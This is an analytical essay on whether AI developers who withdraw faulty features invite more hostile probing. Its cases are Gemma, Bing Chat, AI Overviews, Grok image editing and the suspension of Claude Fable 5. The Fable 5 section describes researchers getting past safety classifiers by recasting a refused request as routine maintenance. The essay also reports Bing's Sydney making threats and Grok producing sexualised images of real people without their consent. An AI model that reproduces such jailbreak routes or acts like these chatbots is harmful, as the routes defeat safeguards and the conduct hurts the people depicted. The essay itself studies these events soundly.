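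Senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about a false accusation that Google's Gemma model had made against her. Gemma had placed the invented events during a 1987 state senate campaign, but she ran in 1998. She demanded written answers within a week and told Google to "Shut it down until you can control it". According to an Ars Technica report reproduced in Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint* (2025), she published the letter on Friday 31 October, and Google announced hours later that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio.

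Google's announcement did not mention the senator. In the post quoted in Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*, the company said it had seen non-developers asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio and wrote, "We never intended this". News outlets supplied the cause Google had omitted, with eWeek's *Google Pulls Gemma AI After Defamation Claim* (2025) reporting that the decision followed a "strongly worded letter".

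Google's vague statement allowed different interpretations of the removal. One Slashdot reader was surprised that Google had taken the model offline instead of explaining to the senator how such systems work. On that reading, Google gives way to politicians, and its next product is a promising target. Another reader guessed that Google had little to lose, because the model was meant for enthusiasts and the company didn't need to offer it to ordinary users. In that case, the removal reveals almost nothing about how Google would treat a product it values.

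The incident involved very little hostile prompting. Ars Technica called the prompt a "leading question" and noted that anyone looking for hallucinations can easily find them. Castro (2025), in *What Senator Blackburn Gets Wrong About Google's AI*, reported that only the smallest version of the newest Gemma model gave the false answer. The same question about several Democratic senators produced nearly identical accusations. This weakens the charge of political bias and suggests that a prober could have used almost any senator's name.

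Three weeks after the removal, Blackburn extended her demands from one product to all of Google's AI models. In *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025), a press release from her office, she told Google to "Shut your AI models down completely until you can control them". The release also cited a test of Gemini, Google's flagship, which did not invent an accusation when asked the same question as Gemma. Blackburn took this result as proof that Google could have prevented Gemma's failure.

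A second explanation, that Blackburn wrote again because Google had only partly met her request, fits at least as well. She had asked for a shutdown, but Google removed Gemma from one website while developers kept using it elsewhere, and she complained that this did nothing to contain the model. She had also been accusing Google of bias against conservatives before the removal, and would probably have continued if Google had refused. Her second letter relied on the old failures and didn't report a new one.

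Some Slashdot readers did probe with new prompts after the withdrawal. One asked about the actor John Cusack and the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi and reported finding no accusations against either. Another wanted to know whether anyone had repeated the original question, and how many attempts it had taken. But the readers were arguing about whether the model was biased against Republicans, and none suggested that another bad answer might get another product removed.

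### Instagram, Google Earth and the return of GPT-4o

An Instagram feature let people type the name of a public account and have Meta's chatbot generate a picture of the account's owner. Meta announced the feature on the morning of 7 July and removed it on the afternoon of 10 July, according to the timestamps in its *Introducing Muse Image* (2026). The image model behind the feature, Muse Image, stayed available.

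Critics didn't need hostile prompts to find fault with Meta's image maker. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that account holders had to opt out, and that Meta didn't notify them when somebody used their likeness. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* described a woman who didn't know a picture used her face until a colleague mentioned it. The consumer group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy, and the talent agency CAA wanted Meta to get clear consent first. Meta answered that the tool blocked violent, sexual and defamatory pictures of real people, but this didn't address the critics' objections to harmless pictures.

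Meta then said it had "heard the feedback". An onlooker could conclude that Meta responds to organised criticism, but not that it responds to people breaking its products. The critics also seemed satisfied. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, quoted the actors' union SAG-AFTRA calling the removal "the responsible thing to do". Blackburn got part of what she wanted and demanded more, while the union got at least as much as it had asked for and thanked the company. Two cases can't establish a rule, and a union has different aims from a senator, but the contrast suggests that how fully a developer concedes may matter as much as whether it concedes at all.

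The Google Earth tool attracted far more probing in less time. The Next Web's *Google pulls its Earth AI image tool one day after launch* listed some of the resulting images. BBC Verify, the broadcaster's fact-checking team, generated images of a toppled Eiffel Tower and Russian tanks in Kyiv. The news agency AFP made images of explosions in Paris, the technology site 404 Media made one of a homeless encampment in Los Angeles, and NPR made one of Iran's Kharg Island on fire. Most of the documented probers were therefore journalists and investigators.

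Their reasons were specific to this product. Van Ess pointed out that removing a real building from Google Earth takes a government request, while adding a fake one took only a one-sentence prompt. Godin, the Bellingcat researcher, also feared that governments would more easily dismiss real satellite images as fake. People with these worries would have tested the tool even if Google had never withdrawn anything.

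The Next Web, however, described the episode as part of "a series of rapid launches and retreats" by Google and compared it with the Gemini pictures of 2024. Expectations form only after somebody notices a pattern like this, and a campaigner who read the article could easily raise their estimate of r. The article appeared after the withdrawal, so it can't explain the probing of the tool. A relaunch would be a better test, but Google does not appear to have restored the feature yet.

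Public pressure can also bring a withdrawn model back. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update it had undone in April, from ChatGPT. Many users missed GPT-4o's warmth or had built their work around it. They complained on Reddit and other sites, and within days Sam Altman restored it for paying subscribers, without anyone having to make a model fail. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after giving about two weeks' notice.

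A withdrawal that other users can reverse is worth less to a campaigner who wants the feature gone, although the campaigner might still conclude that OpenAI yields to pressure and is worth attacking. The campaigner in the earlier example values a permanent withdrawal at v = 10 and probes if r is above 0.4. If a likely return halves that value to 5, the expected prize becomes 1 + 5r, which exceeds 5 only if r is above 0.8. Google's six-month pause of Gemini's pictures should also have been worth less to campaigners than a permanent removal. Developers who call a withdrawal a pause, and then restore the feature, may therefore attract fewer campaigners than those who withdraw features for good.

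### Inferring cause from these cases

The Tay and Google Earth cases show that hostile prompting can help get a feature withdrawn within a day, so probers can reasonably think r is above zero. It is much harder to tell whether the withdrawals then caused more probing. Nobody quoted in the coverage of these cases gave an earlier withdrawal as a reason for probing. This is weak evidence against such an effect, since reporters seldom ask probers what they expect a company to do, and people who probe to force a withdrawal may prefer not to admit it.

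The table also includes only cases that became news. Developers fix many faults by changing a filter or retraining a model without announcing it, so outsiders can't compare what followed those fixes with what followed the withdrawals. The table leaves out products that developers kept running, such as Microsoft's Bing Chat and Google's AI Overviews. It also leaves out Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which went offline because of a government order.

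Even a complete list of public failures could wrongly suggest that withdrawing a feature invites more hostile probing. Suppose there are 100 failures, half grave and half mild. Hostile probing increases after 60% of the grave failures and 20% of the mild ones, whether or not the developer withdraws the feature. Developers withdraw the feature after 40 of the grave failures and 10 of the mild ones.

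| Response | Grave failures | Mild failures | Cases followed by more probing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature withdrawn | 40 | 10 | 24 + 2 = 26 | 52% |
| Feature kept | 10 | 40 | 6 + 8 = 14 | 28% |

In this example, more probing follows withdrawing a feature nearly twice as often as keeping it, even though withdrawal has no effect. A fair comparison would include only grave failures, 60% of which are followed by more probing whether or not the developer kept the feature. That comparison isn't possible with only six withdrawals, each of a different kind of product.

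Probers also see a selected sample. Suppose a developer has 40 public failures and withdraws the feature after four of them, so the true r is 10%. If people remember all four withdrawals but only four of the other 36 cases, they will estimate r at 50%, which is enough to attract the campaigner, who needs 40%. Headlines that group quick withdrawals together could encourage probing even if developers usually keep their features. A developer might correct the impression by publishing how it responded to every serious failure, although hobbyists could also use the list to decide what to try.

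Publicity is a separate cause of probing, because a viral failure attracts new probers even if the developer keeps the feature. A withdrawal brings a second round of articles, and any probing they cause is an effect of withdrawing. But that probing would come from curiosity, not from an expectation that the developer will retreat again. A developer could reduce curiosity by withdrawing the feature more quietly, whereas a reputation for giving way would last until the next launch.

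The timing of the probing and who does it might help to show whether publicity or expectations caused it. Probing prompted by publicity should fade with the news and attract hobbyists as well as campaigners. Probing based on expectations should resume when the developer releases something new, and should come mostly from people who want the product gone. The Verge's tests came three weeks after the Gemma affair, on the release of a new image generator, so they fit either explanation. They also fit a third explanation, that technology reporters test new products as part of their job.

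Growing use complicates every comparison over time. Less than two weeks after Meta withdrew Galactica, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and people immediately began trying to jailbreak it. An industry-wide count of hostile prompts would have risen enormously just after Meta withdrew Galactica, almost entirely because ChatGPT was new and very popular. Hostile prompts therefore need to be measured relative to use. If a product's users triple while its hostile prompts double, hostile prompts per user fall by a third.

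More people also now probe AI tools as part of their work. BBC Verify and 404 Media both began in 2023, after Microsoft had withdrawn Tay and Meta had withdrawn Galactica. The Google Earth tool faced organised teams that could publish fakes within hours, and Google's reputation did not cause that difference.

Circumstances can matter more than whether a company withdraws a feature. Motherboard noted that XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China, had never received the abuse that Tay did. Microsoft made both bots and counted about 40 million XiaoIce users, so neither low use nor the developer's reputation can explain the difference. Twitter's culture, Chinese censorship and Tay's "repeat after me" weakness are all plausible reasons. If abuse can differ this much between similar products before any withdrawal, a modest change after a withdrawal would be very hard to detect.

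### Data that could settle the question

No published study appears to have measured hostile probing before and after an AI developer withdrew a feature. Developers hold the most useful data, because their safety classifiers already flag suspicious requests. A company could compare flagged requests per million on its remaining products in the weeks before and after a withdrawal. It would have to keep the classifier's settings fixed, because a stricter filter flags more requests even when users' behavior hasn't changed. Someone would also need to read a sample of the flagged requests, since a classifier can't reliably distinguish hostile probing from a clumsy question or a good-faith test.

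A before-and-after count from one company would still mix the effect of the withdrawal with the effects of publicity and changing use. Economists often deal with this by comparing changes in two groups, a method called difference in differences. Suppose flagged requests on one developer's remaining products rise from 40 to 60 per million after a withdrawal. At a second developer, which had a similar failure with similar coverage but kept its feature, they rise from 50 to 65. The increase is 20 at the first developer and 15 at the second, so the withdrawal might account for the extra 5. This assumes that both rates would have changed by the same amount without the withdrawal, which researchers could partly check by comparing earlier months. They would need many such pairs before trusting the result.

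Outsiders could do a cruder version with public records. Incident registers such as the OECD's could supply dates for reported failures. Archives of jailbreak forums would be better for studying motives, because posts are dated and people often explain what they are trying to do. Researchers could check whether the share of posts that mention getting a feature removed grows after a developer withdraws one and falls after a developer keeps one despite a failure. They could also track which developers' products the posts target. If posts targeting the developer that had just withdrawn a feature increased, with no matching increase for its competitors, the change would be hard to attribute to general publicity about AI failures.

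## Features kept running under attack

Some developers have kept a product running after failures as embarrassing as the ones that ended Tay and Galactica. If refusing to withdraw a feature discourages hostile probing, attempts to break these products should have declined, or shifted to developers that withdraw features more readily.

### BlenderBot 3 and Bing Chat

Meta opened BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that could search the internet, to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. Over its first weekend, people posted conversations in which it repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories and insulted Mark Zuckerberg. Meta left the demo up. Fortune (2022) quoted Joelle Pineau, the head of Meta's fundamental AI research, who called the offensive answers "painful" to see but argued that developers needed public demos to build better chatbots.

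Pineau said in a statement, reproduced in Meta's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), that a quarter of participants had given feedback on 260,000 of the bot's messages and had flagged 0.11% of them as inappropriate. That is about 290 messages, but a dozen would have been enough to cause bad press. The rate also reflects ordinary use. Someone who spends an hour trying to get an offensive answer is much more likely to get one, and has little reason to flag it.

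To prepare for hostile users, Meta required everyone who used the demo to agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose. This made probing almost no harder, because anyone can tick a box and ignore it. More substantially, Meta had developed training methods that used a person's behaviour across conversations to discount feedback that seemed suspicious. These methods would have made it harder for a hostile group to corrupt later versions through feedback, but the group could still get a screenshot of an offensive statement from the current one.

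Three months later, Meta did the opposite with Galactica and pulled it. Its defence of BlenderBot 3 hadn't kept people from mocking the new model, and anyone who expected Meta to defend Galactica the same way would have been wrong. Meta had presented BlenderBot 3 as research and entertainment, but Galactica as a tool for scientists. A rude chatbot is easier to defend than an unreliable reference work, so probers may learn little about how a developer will handle one from its firmness over the other.

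Microsoft began testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine with a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. Within days, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot declared its love, made threats or called itself Sydney, an internal code name. Microsoft had suspended Tay within 16 hours, but it kept Bing Chat running. The company explained in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, that Bing could "be prompted/provoked" into answers with an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. It also thanked the people testing the chatbot's limits, including some who had kept a conversation going for two hours.

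Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, reported on 17 February that Microsoft was considering a cap on conversation length. Microsoft imposed one the same day. The next post in its *The new Bing & Edge* series set the limit at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, with a question and its answer counting as one turn. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new conversation, and the earlier one was cleared from the model's context. A prober could still hold ten five-turn conversations a day, but none could reach the 15 questions at which the trouble usually began.

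This was deterrence by denial, and it took away little that most people used. Microsoft said the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Even so, many users asked for longer chats. In *The new Bing and Edge* the following week, Microsoft raised the limits to 6 turns per session and 60 per day and promised further increases. By 1 June the limits were 30 and 300, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

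The June limit allowed conversations twice as long as the ones that had caused trouble in February, so by then the cap can't have been preventing a repeat. Microsoft had presumably improved the model in the meantime, so the cap gave the company time to fix it without switching the chatbot off.

Probing continued after the cap, though its target changed. Gizmodo's *Sydney, We Barely Knew You* reported that Bing now ended conversations when users asked about its feelings, and reporters tried to find out whether they could still reach Sydney. Nobody has published a count of such attempts, so we can't tell how quickly they declined. Microsoft's firmness also didn't protect its later products from everyone. A year later, 4chan users competing to get past image filters used Microsoft Designer.

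### AI Overviews in 2024

In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, short generated answers above the ordinary search results, to everyone in the United States. Users soon shared answers that recommended eating rocks and using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google kept the feature and published an explanation, *AI Overviews*, at the end of the month.

Google traced the rocks answer to what it called a data void, a subject on which the web has very little serious material. Hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. One of the few pages that addressed the question was satire republished by a geological software company, and the system treated it as a source. The glue answer came from a discussion forum. Google also reported "nonsensical new searches, seemingly aimed at producing erroneous results", and many faked screenshots, including some about smoking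 while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars.

Both explanations are plausible, though they also suited Google. Google admitted that some of the failures were genuine and made more than a dozen changes. It blocked answers to more of the nonsensical questions, used less satire and forum material, and showed fewer overviews on subjects where they had not been helpful. It said it preferred changes that improve broad sets of searches to fixing searches "one by one".

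Because Google kept the feature running, it could counter faked answers by inviting people to run the search themselves and see whether the alarming answer appeared. This check is imperfect, because Google might have fixed a genuine fault before anyone looked, but outsiders couldn't have run it at all if Google had quickly withdrawn the feature.

Google found answers that broke its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million of the different searches that produced an overview. At that rate, a billion such searches could still yield up to about 140 of these answers, not counting answers that are merely wrong. People looking for bad answers to screenshot will probably always find some in a feature of this size. Keeping the feature running did not stop people from noticing odd results. In June 2026, two years after Google first defended AI Overviews, MediaPost's *A Word That 'Broke' Google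 AI Overviews* (2026) reported that the head of Google Search was explaining how a one-word search had broken the feature.

### Health answers and reworded searches

British charities knew of the health failures about a year before they became news in January 2026. In March 2025, some 70 health organisations met online to discuss Google's summaries. The resulting report, the Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, included an answer that advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Many of these patients need such foods to keep up their weight for treatment. Another answer gave normal ranges for liver blood tests that suited only adult men. Some people with serious liver disease have normal results, so a patient could be falsely reassured and skip a follow-up appointment.

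The report called for Google to suspend AI summaries on health topics in the UK until it had resolved the problems. According to the Patient Information Forum's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*, the charities presented the report to Google in July 2025 and then worked with the Guardian on a series of articles in early 2026. Search Engine Journal reported that Google at first disputed the Guardian's examples and conclusions. By 11 January, however, Google had removed the overviews for two questions about the normal range of liver tests.

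People then tested other wordings. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reported that "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" still produced overviews, and that Google was reviewing these new examples. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) concluded that Google had acted only on the phrases the Guardian had flagged. But Storyboard18 reported that within hours the reworded searches had also stopped producing overviews, although Google still offered to answer them in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search.

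The testers found a gap, publicised it and apparently got it closed the same day, which gives them a good reason to try a third wording. Suppose a charity values each removed answer at 1, Google removes 80% of the answers the charity publicises, and the effort of trying a new wording counts as 0.1. If half of the new wordings bring up a bad answer, each attempt is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the charity keeps going. If Google instead repairs the whole family of questions and only one new wording in ten brings up a bad answer, each attempt is worth 0.08, less than the effort it takes, so the charity stops.

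A single clean result doesn't show that a repair has worked. The charities reported that identical questions hardly ever produced the same answer twice. If a question goes wrong one time in five, a tester who asks it once has an 80% chance of missing the fault, and one who asks it ten times has an 11% chance. Serious testers therefore have to repeat their questions, so a developer that sees a burst of near-identical searches may be seeing careful testing rather than an attack.

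The extra testing is probably good for patients, since the charities want correct answers and have the expertise to recognise wrong ones. The order of events should worry Google more. British Liver Trust (2026) says it identified the liver-test problem in early 2025. The charities took their evidence to Google privately in July, and the visible change came about six months later, within days of the Guardian's articles. Google may have been working on the problem quietly, but a charity deciding how to report the next error has reason to conclude that press coverage gets results. A developer that responds mainly to publicity gives good-faith testers a reason to behave more like hostile probers.

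Google's explanation made this worse. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) quoted the company as saying its clinicians had found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate". If Google considered the removed answers accurate, it withdrew them under pressure, and campaigners should expect it to do so again. Google could have avoided this impression by saying which answers were wrong.

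The charities got far less than they had asked for and kept pressing for more. The British Liver Trust welcomed the change but warned that a differently worded question might still bring up a misleading answer. The Patient Information Forum followed with an open letter asking the UK government to lead work on a national framework for AI health information. It also pointed to a German court ruling that Google is liable for false statements in AI Overviews. That ruling gives Google a stronger reason to fix bad answers than screenshots do.

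### Grok's image editing

Grok's image editing harmed people who had never used it, whereas in the cases above the harm usually fell on the person who read the bad answer, who could at least decide whether to use the product. Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and is built into his social network, X. In late December 2025, X let users edit other people's pictures with Grok without those people's permission. Users replied to photographs of women with requests to put them in bikinis or transparent clothing, and Grok posted the results publicly underneath.

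Musk first treated the trend as a joke, sharing a picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December. As complaints grew, he warned on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X said it would remove such material and suspend the accounts responsible. On 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images through Grok's replies, and a spokesman for the British prime minister objected that this merely turned making unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January, X said it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

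X thus punished users first, then made access more expensive, and only then tried blocking requests. Punishment was a poor choice here because the woman in the picture has already been harmed by the time X suspends an account. Blocking the request protects her by stopping Grok from making the picture, whoever asks for it.

Three organisations sampled images Grok had posted to estimate how many were sexualised. AI Forensics, a European research group, examined about 20,000 images from the last week of December and found that just over half of those with people in them showed people in minimal clothing. The New York Times counted 4.4 million images over nine days from 31 December, up from about 300,000 in the previous nine days, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000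 from 4.6 million images posted over 11 days. It classified them with an AI system and checked the apparent pictures of children by hand. From this sample, it estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images, of which some 23,000 appeared to show children.

The 1.8 million and 3 million figures differ mostly because the Center included men and children and covered two more days. Sampling error hardly affects the Center's total, but it matters more for its estimate of 23,000 pictures of children among 4.6 million images. That estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. The Center also did not look at the prompts or the original pictures, so its total includes some images of invented people and some that the people shown had wanted, and does not measure how many were made without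 consent.

The delay looks very harmful even on the lower estimate, which averages 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. If X had switched the tool off on 3 January, when Musk issued his warning, it might have prevented about 1.2 million of them by the end of 8 January. Some users would have gone to other programs, but those would not have posted the picture under the woman's own photograph for her followers to see.

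Most of these users wanted the pictures and weren't trying to embarrass xAI or get the tool removed. Withdrawal would have been a loss to them, so v was negative, and they would have welcomed a promise never to withdraw the tool. Refusing to withdraw it therefore deterred none of them and let them keep making pictures.

The chain-store models also leave out everyone except the developer and the prober. In the earlier example with 20 campaigners, a developer accepted a loss of 1 to avoid losing 28 later. If holding firm also causes bystanders 100 in harm, the developer still gains 27, but everyone together loses 73. Regulators can change this calculation by making the developer pay for some of that harm. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, and Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. California's attorney general followed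 on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January. Country-wide blocks are forced exits, which can make it pointless for a developer to build a reputation for firmness.

The restrictions moved some of the probing elsewhere. Reporters found that Grok's separate app and website still produced pictures that X had begun to block. In tests published in early February, nine Reuters reporters submitted photographs of themselves and one another wearing clothes, and often told Grok that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts in the first round and 29 of 43 in a later one. Competing chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused similar requests. It was therefore technically possible to refuse them without taking the product offline, but xAI had still not managed to do so reliably.

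### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who bore most of the harm | First announced limit | Could the fault be fixed with the feature running? | Later probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3, 2022 | Users, and groups it insulted | None | Partly, by retraining | People mocked Meta's next model |
| Bing Chat, 2023 | Users | 10 days after launch | Yes, with shorter chats | Reporters looked for Sydney |
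| AI Overviews, 2024 | Users who followed bad advice | About two weeks after launch | Mostly, by showing fewer overviews | Odd searches still caused failures in 2026 |
| AI Overviews on health, 2026 | Patients | Days after press coverage | Yes, but rewording exposed gaps | Testers tried new wordings at once |
| Grok image editing, 2025–26 | People in the pictures | About two weeks after launch | Yes, by refusing requests | Reporters tried the app and new prompts |

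People kept probing in some form after each of these decisions. That counts against the idea that a developer can end probing by refusing to withdraw a feature, but it doesn't show that withdrawal would have worked better. These products stayed online, some with enormous audiences, so they would have attracted testers anyway. Refusing should deter only people who want a feature withdrawn, and few of the people involved seem to have wanted that, except perhaps the charities.

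The cases suggest when a developer can reasonably keep a feature running. Microsoft's chatbot had strange conversations that alarmed mainly the people having them, and the company had an effective limit in place after ten days. A bad answer about a liver test is more serious, because the patient may not realise anything is wrong. With Grok, the injured people could not protect themselves by avoiding the product, and each day of delay injured more people. A reputation for firmness is a weak reason to expose strangers to that harm, particularly when it would not have deterred the users causing it.

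### Firmness, indifference and narrowing

A developer that keeps a faulty feature running may not care about the fault. Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reported that Sydney had unsettled users months before Microsoft launched the new Bing, so Microsoft may have stayed calm in February partly because it had already ignored the problem. An indifferent developer would look strong in Kreps and Wilson's model, since it also never retreats. Campaigners would learn to leave it alone, but its users would be no safer.

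Outsiders can partly tell whether a developer is standing firm on principle by watching what it repairs. Such a developer should fix serious faults, including privately reported ones, while it defends the feature. By this test, Microsoft's cap was a better response than X's threats to its users. Google did well in 2024, when it published its changes within weeks, but less well on health, where private warnings seem to have achieved little.

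The objection is much weaker if the developer can narrow a feature instead of removing it or leaving it unchanged. Narrowing can stop the known harm without giving a campaigner the removal they wanted or depriving everyone else of the product. The developer can then loosen the limits in stages and watch for trouble, as Microsoft did over four months, whereas a relaunch after a withdrawal exposes the whole feature to new attention at once.

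Narrowing a feature works best when the developer can recognise something the harmful requests have in common. Bing's failures came in long conversations, which software can detect by counting turns. Requests to undress people in photographs are harder to detect, but competing companies managed to refuse them. Questions about liver tests are harder still, because patients can phrase them in countless ways and most health questions are harmless. A limit wide enough to catch every bad answer would remove many good ones, while people could get around a narrow one by rewording the question. Outsiders can check for both problems. *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, an audit from May 2026, for instance, examined which searches trigger an overview separately from whether its claims are faithful.

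Sometimes blocking harmful requests would leave little of the feature. Google Earth's image tool could have blocked requests for bombed hospitals and missile silos, but a convincing fake of an ordinary building in the wrong place can also deceive people, and the tool's purpose was to add things that weren't there. When a feature is hurting strangers and the developer does not yet know which requests cause the harm, it may have to switch the feature off and bring back a narrower version later, as Google did with Gemini's pictures of people.

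## The government-ordered suspension of Claude Fable 5

Google and Microsoft chose for themselves whether to pull a faulty feature, but Anthropic did not have that choice with Claude Fable 5, its newest public model. US officials had learned of a jailbreak for the model and wanted it taken offline. Anthropic thought the jailbreak was too minor to justify that. On 12 June 2026, the government placed Fable 5 under export controls, and as a result nobody could use it by the end of the evening.

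### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for everybody, so Anthropic added safety classifiers to it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set these to refuse many probably harmless requests, which left a margin for error around the dangerous ones.

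Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software weaknesses despite the classifiers. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Amazon told administration officials about this on the evening of Thursday 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

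Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which drew on a copy seen by Bloomberg. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off.

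Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, realised what the letter meant, he called Lutnick, who confirmed that the goal was to take the models offline.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and on 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after it went offline.

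### The dispute over the jailbreak

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. He claimed, according to Tom's Hardware, that a trusted partner of both sides had broken through the guardrails separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it issued the controls "reluctantly" after Amodei declined.

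The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the suspension. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited an unnamed source who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). If Kessler and Albergotti's source are right, Amazon's report contributed less to the suspension than the sequence of events suggests.

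Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that Friday, warned that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic later tested other models to check its claim that the jailbreak offered nothing new. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit.

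Anthropic had also shown Amazon's findings to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security and has advised the US government. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, reported that she concluded the researchers had reworded a refused request as routine maintenance and then done part of the remaining work by hand. She argued that defenders need that kind of help every day and that trying to block it "would only weaken the model for defense". A sceptic might give her opinion alone little weight because Anthropic picked her as a reviewer, but about 100 security professionals from many companies signed an open letter against the controls, pointing out that other models could do the same work.

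The results from weaker models are good evidence that Amazon's researchers had not extracted anything very dangerous. But they don't fully address the government's concerns, because officials also worried about what else people could extract by getting past the same safeguards. If a simple rewording gets past some of the safeguards, a cleverer one might get past more, which would be more dangerous with Fable 5 than with Haiku. An official told Axios that other models did not reach the bar Mythos had set, which would explain why the government did not act against GPT-5.5.

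This worry had some independent support. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken Fable 5 within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer agentic tasks. Anthropic maintained that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, and that because the safeguards also blocked a wide margin of less dangerous requests, people could get past the edge of the safeguards without reaching the dangerous ones.

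Loveless, a lawyer, gave the clearest defence of the order from outside the administration. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* set out the case that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a frontier AI model is the sort of dual-use capability they exist to govern. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more cautious, calling the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. Governments have not traditionally treated a foreigner's use of software on an American server as an export. Commerce would therefore have to justify a ban on all foreign access by showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*) that restrictions on frontier models may sometimes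 be warranted, but only under clear rules and consistent standards. These arguments mostly concern the government's power to act, and one can accept them and still think this jailbreak was a poor reason to use it.

Politics makes the episode harder to interpret. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon in a dispute over the use of its models in autonomous weapons, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the controls. Sacks denied any connection. A prober who believes the denial should expect similar treatment for any developer with a similar model, while one who doesn't should expect it mainly for developers that have quarrelled with the administration.

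### The terms of return

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported. A persistent attacker would still get through occasionally, although Anthropic says that what gets through is too vague to help. The figure covers only that technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles new wordings.

A US official told Axios that the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, found the first repairs insufficient and asked for more. By the end of the month, according to Anthropic, the Center's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. This is odd, because weakness in the old safeguards had supposedly justified the suspension. The Center's own findings would be better evidence than either side's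 summary.

The new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, which then go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Attacks are so rare that even a fairly accurate classifier flags mostly harmless requests. For example, if one coding request in 10,000 is an attack, and the classifier catches it but also flags one harmless request in 100, about 99% of the requests it flags will be harmless. Moussouris was therefore partly right. Anthropic blocked the technique, but the change made the service worse for defenders and other programmers.

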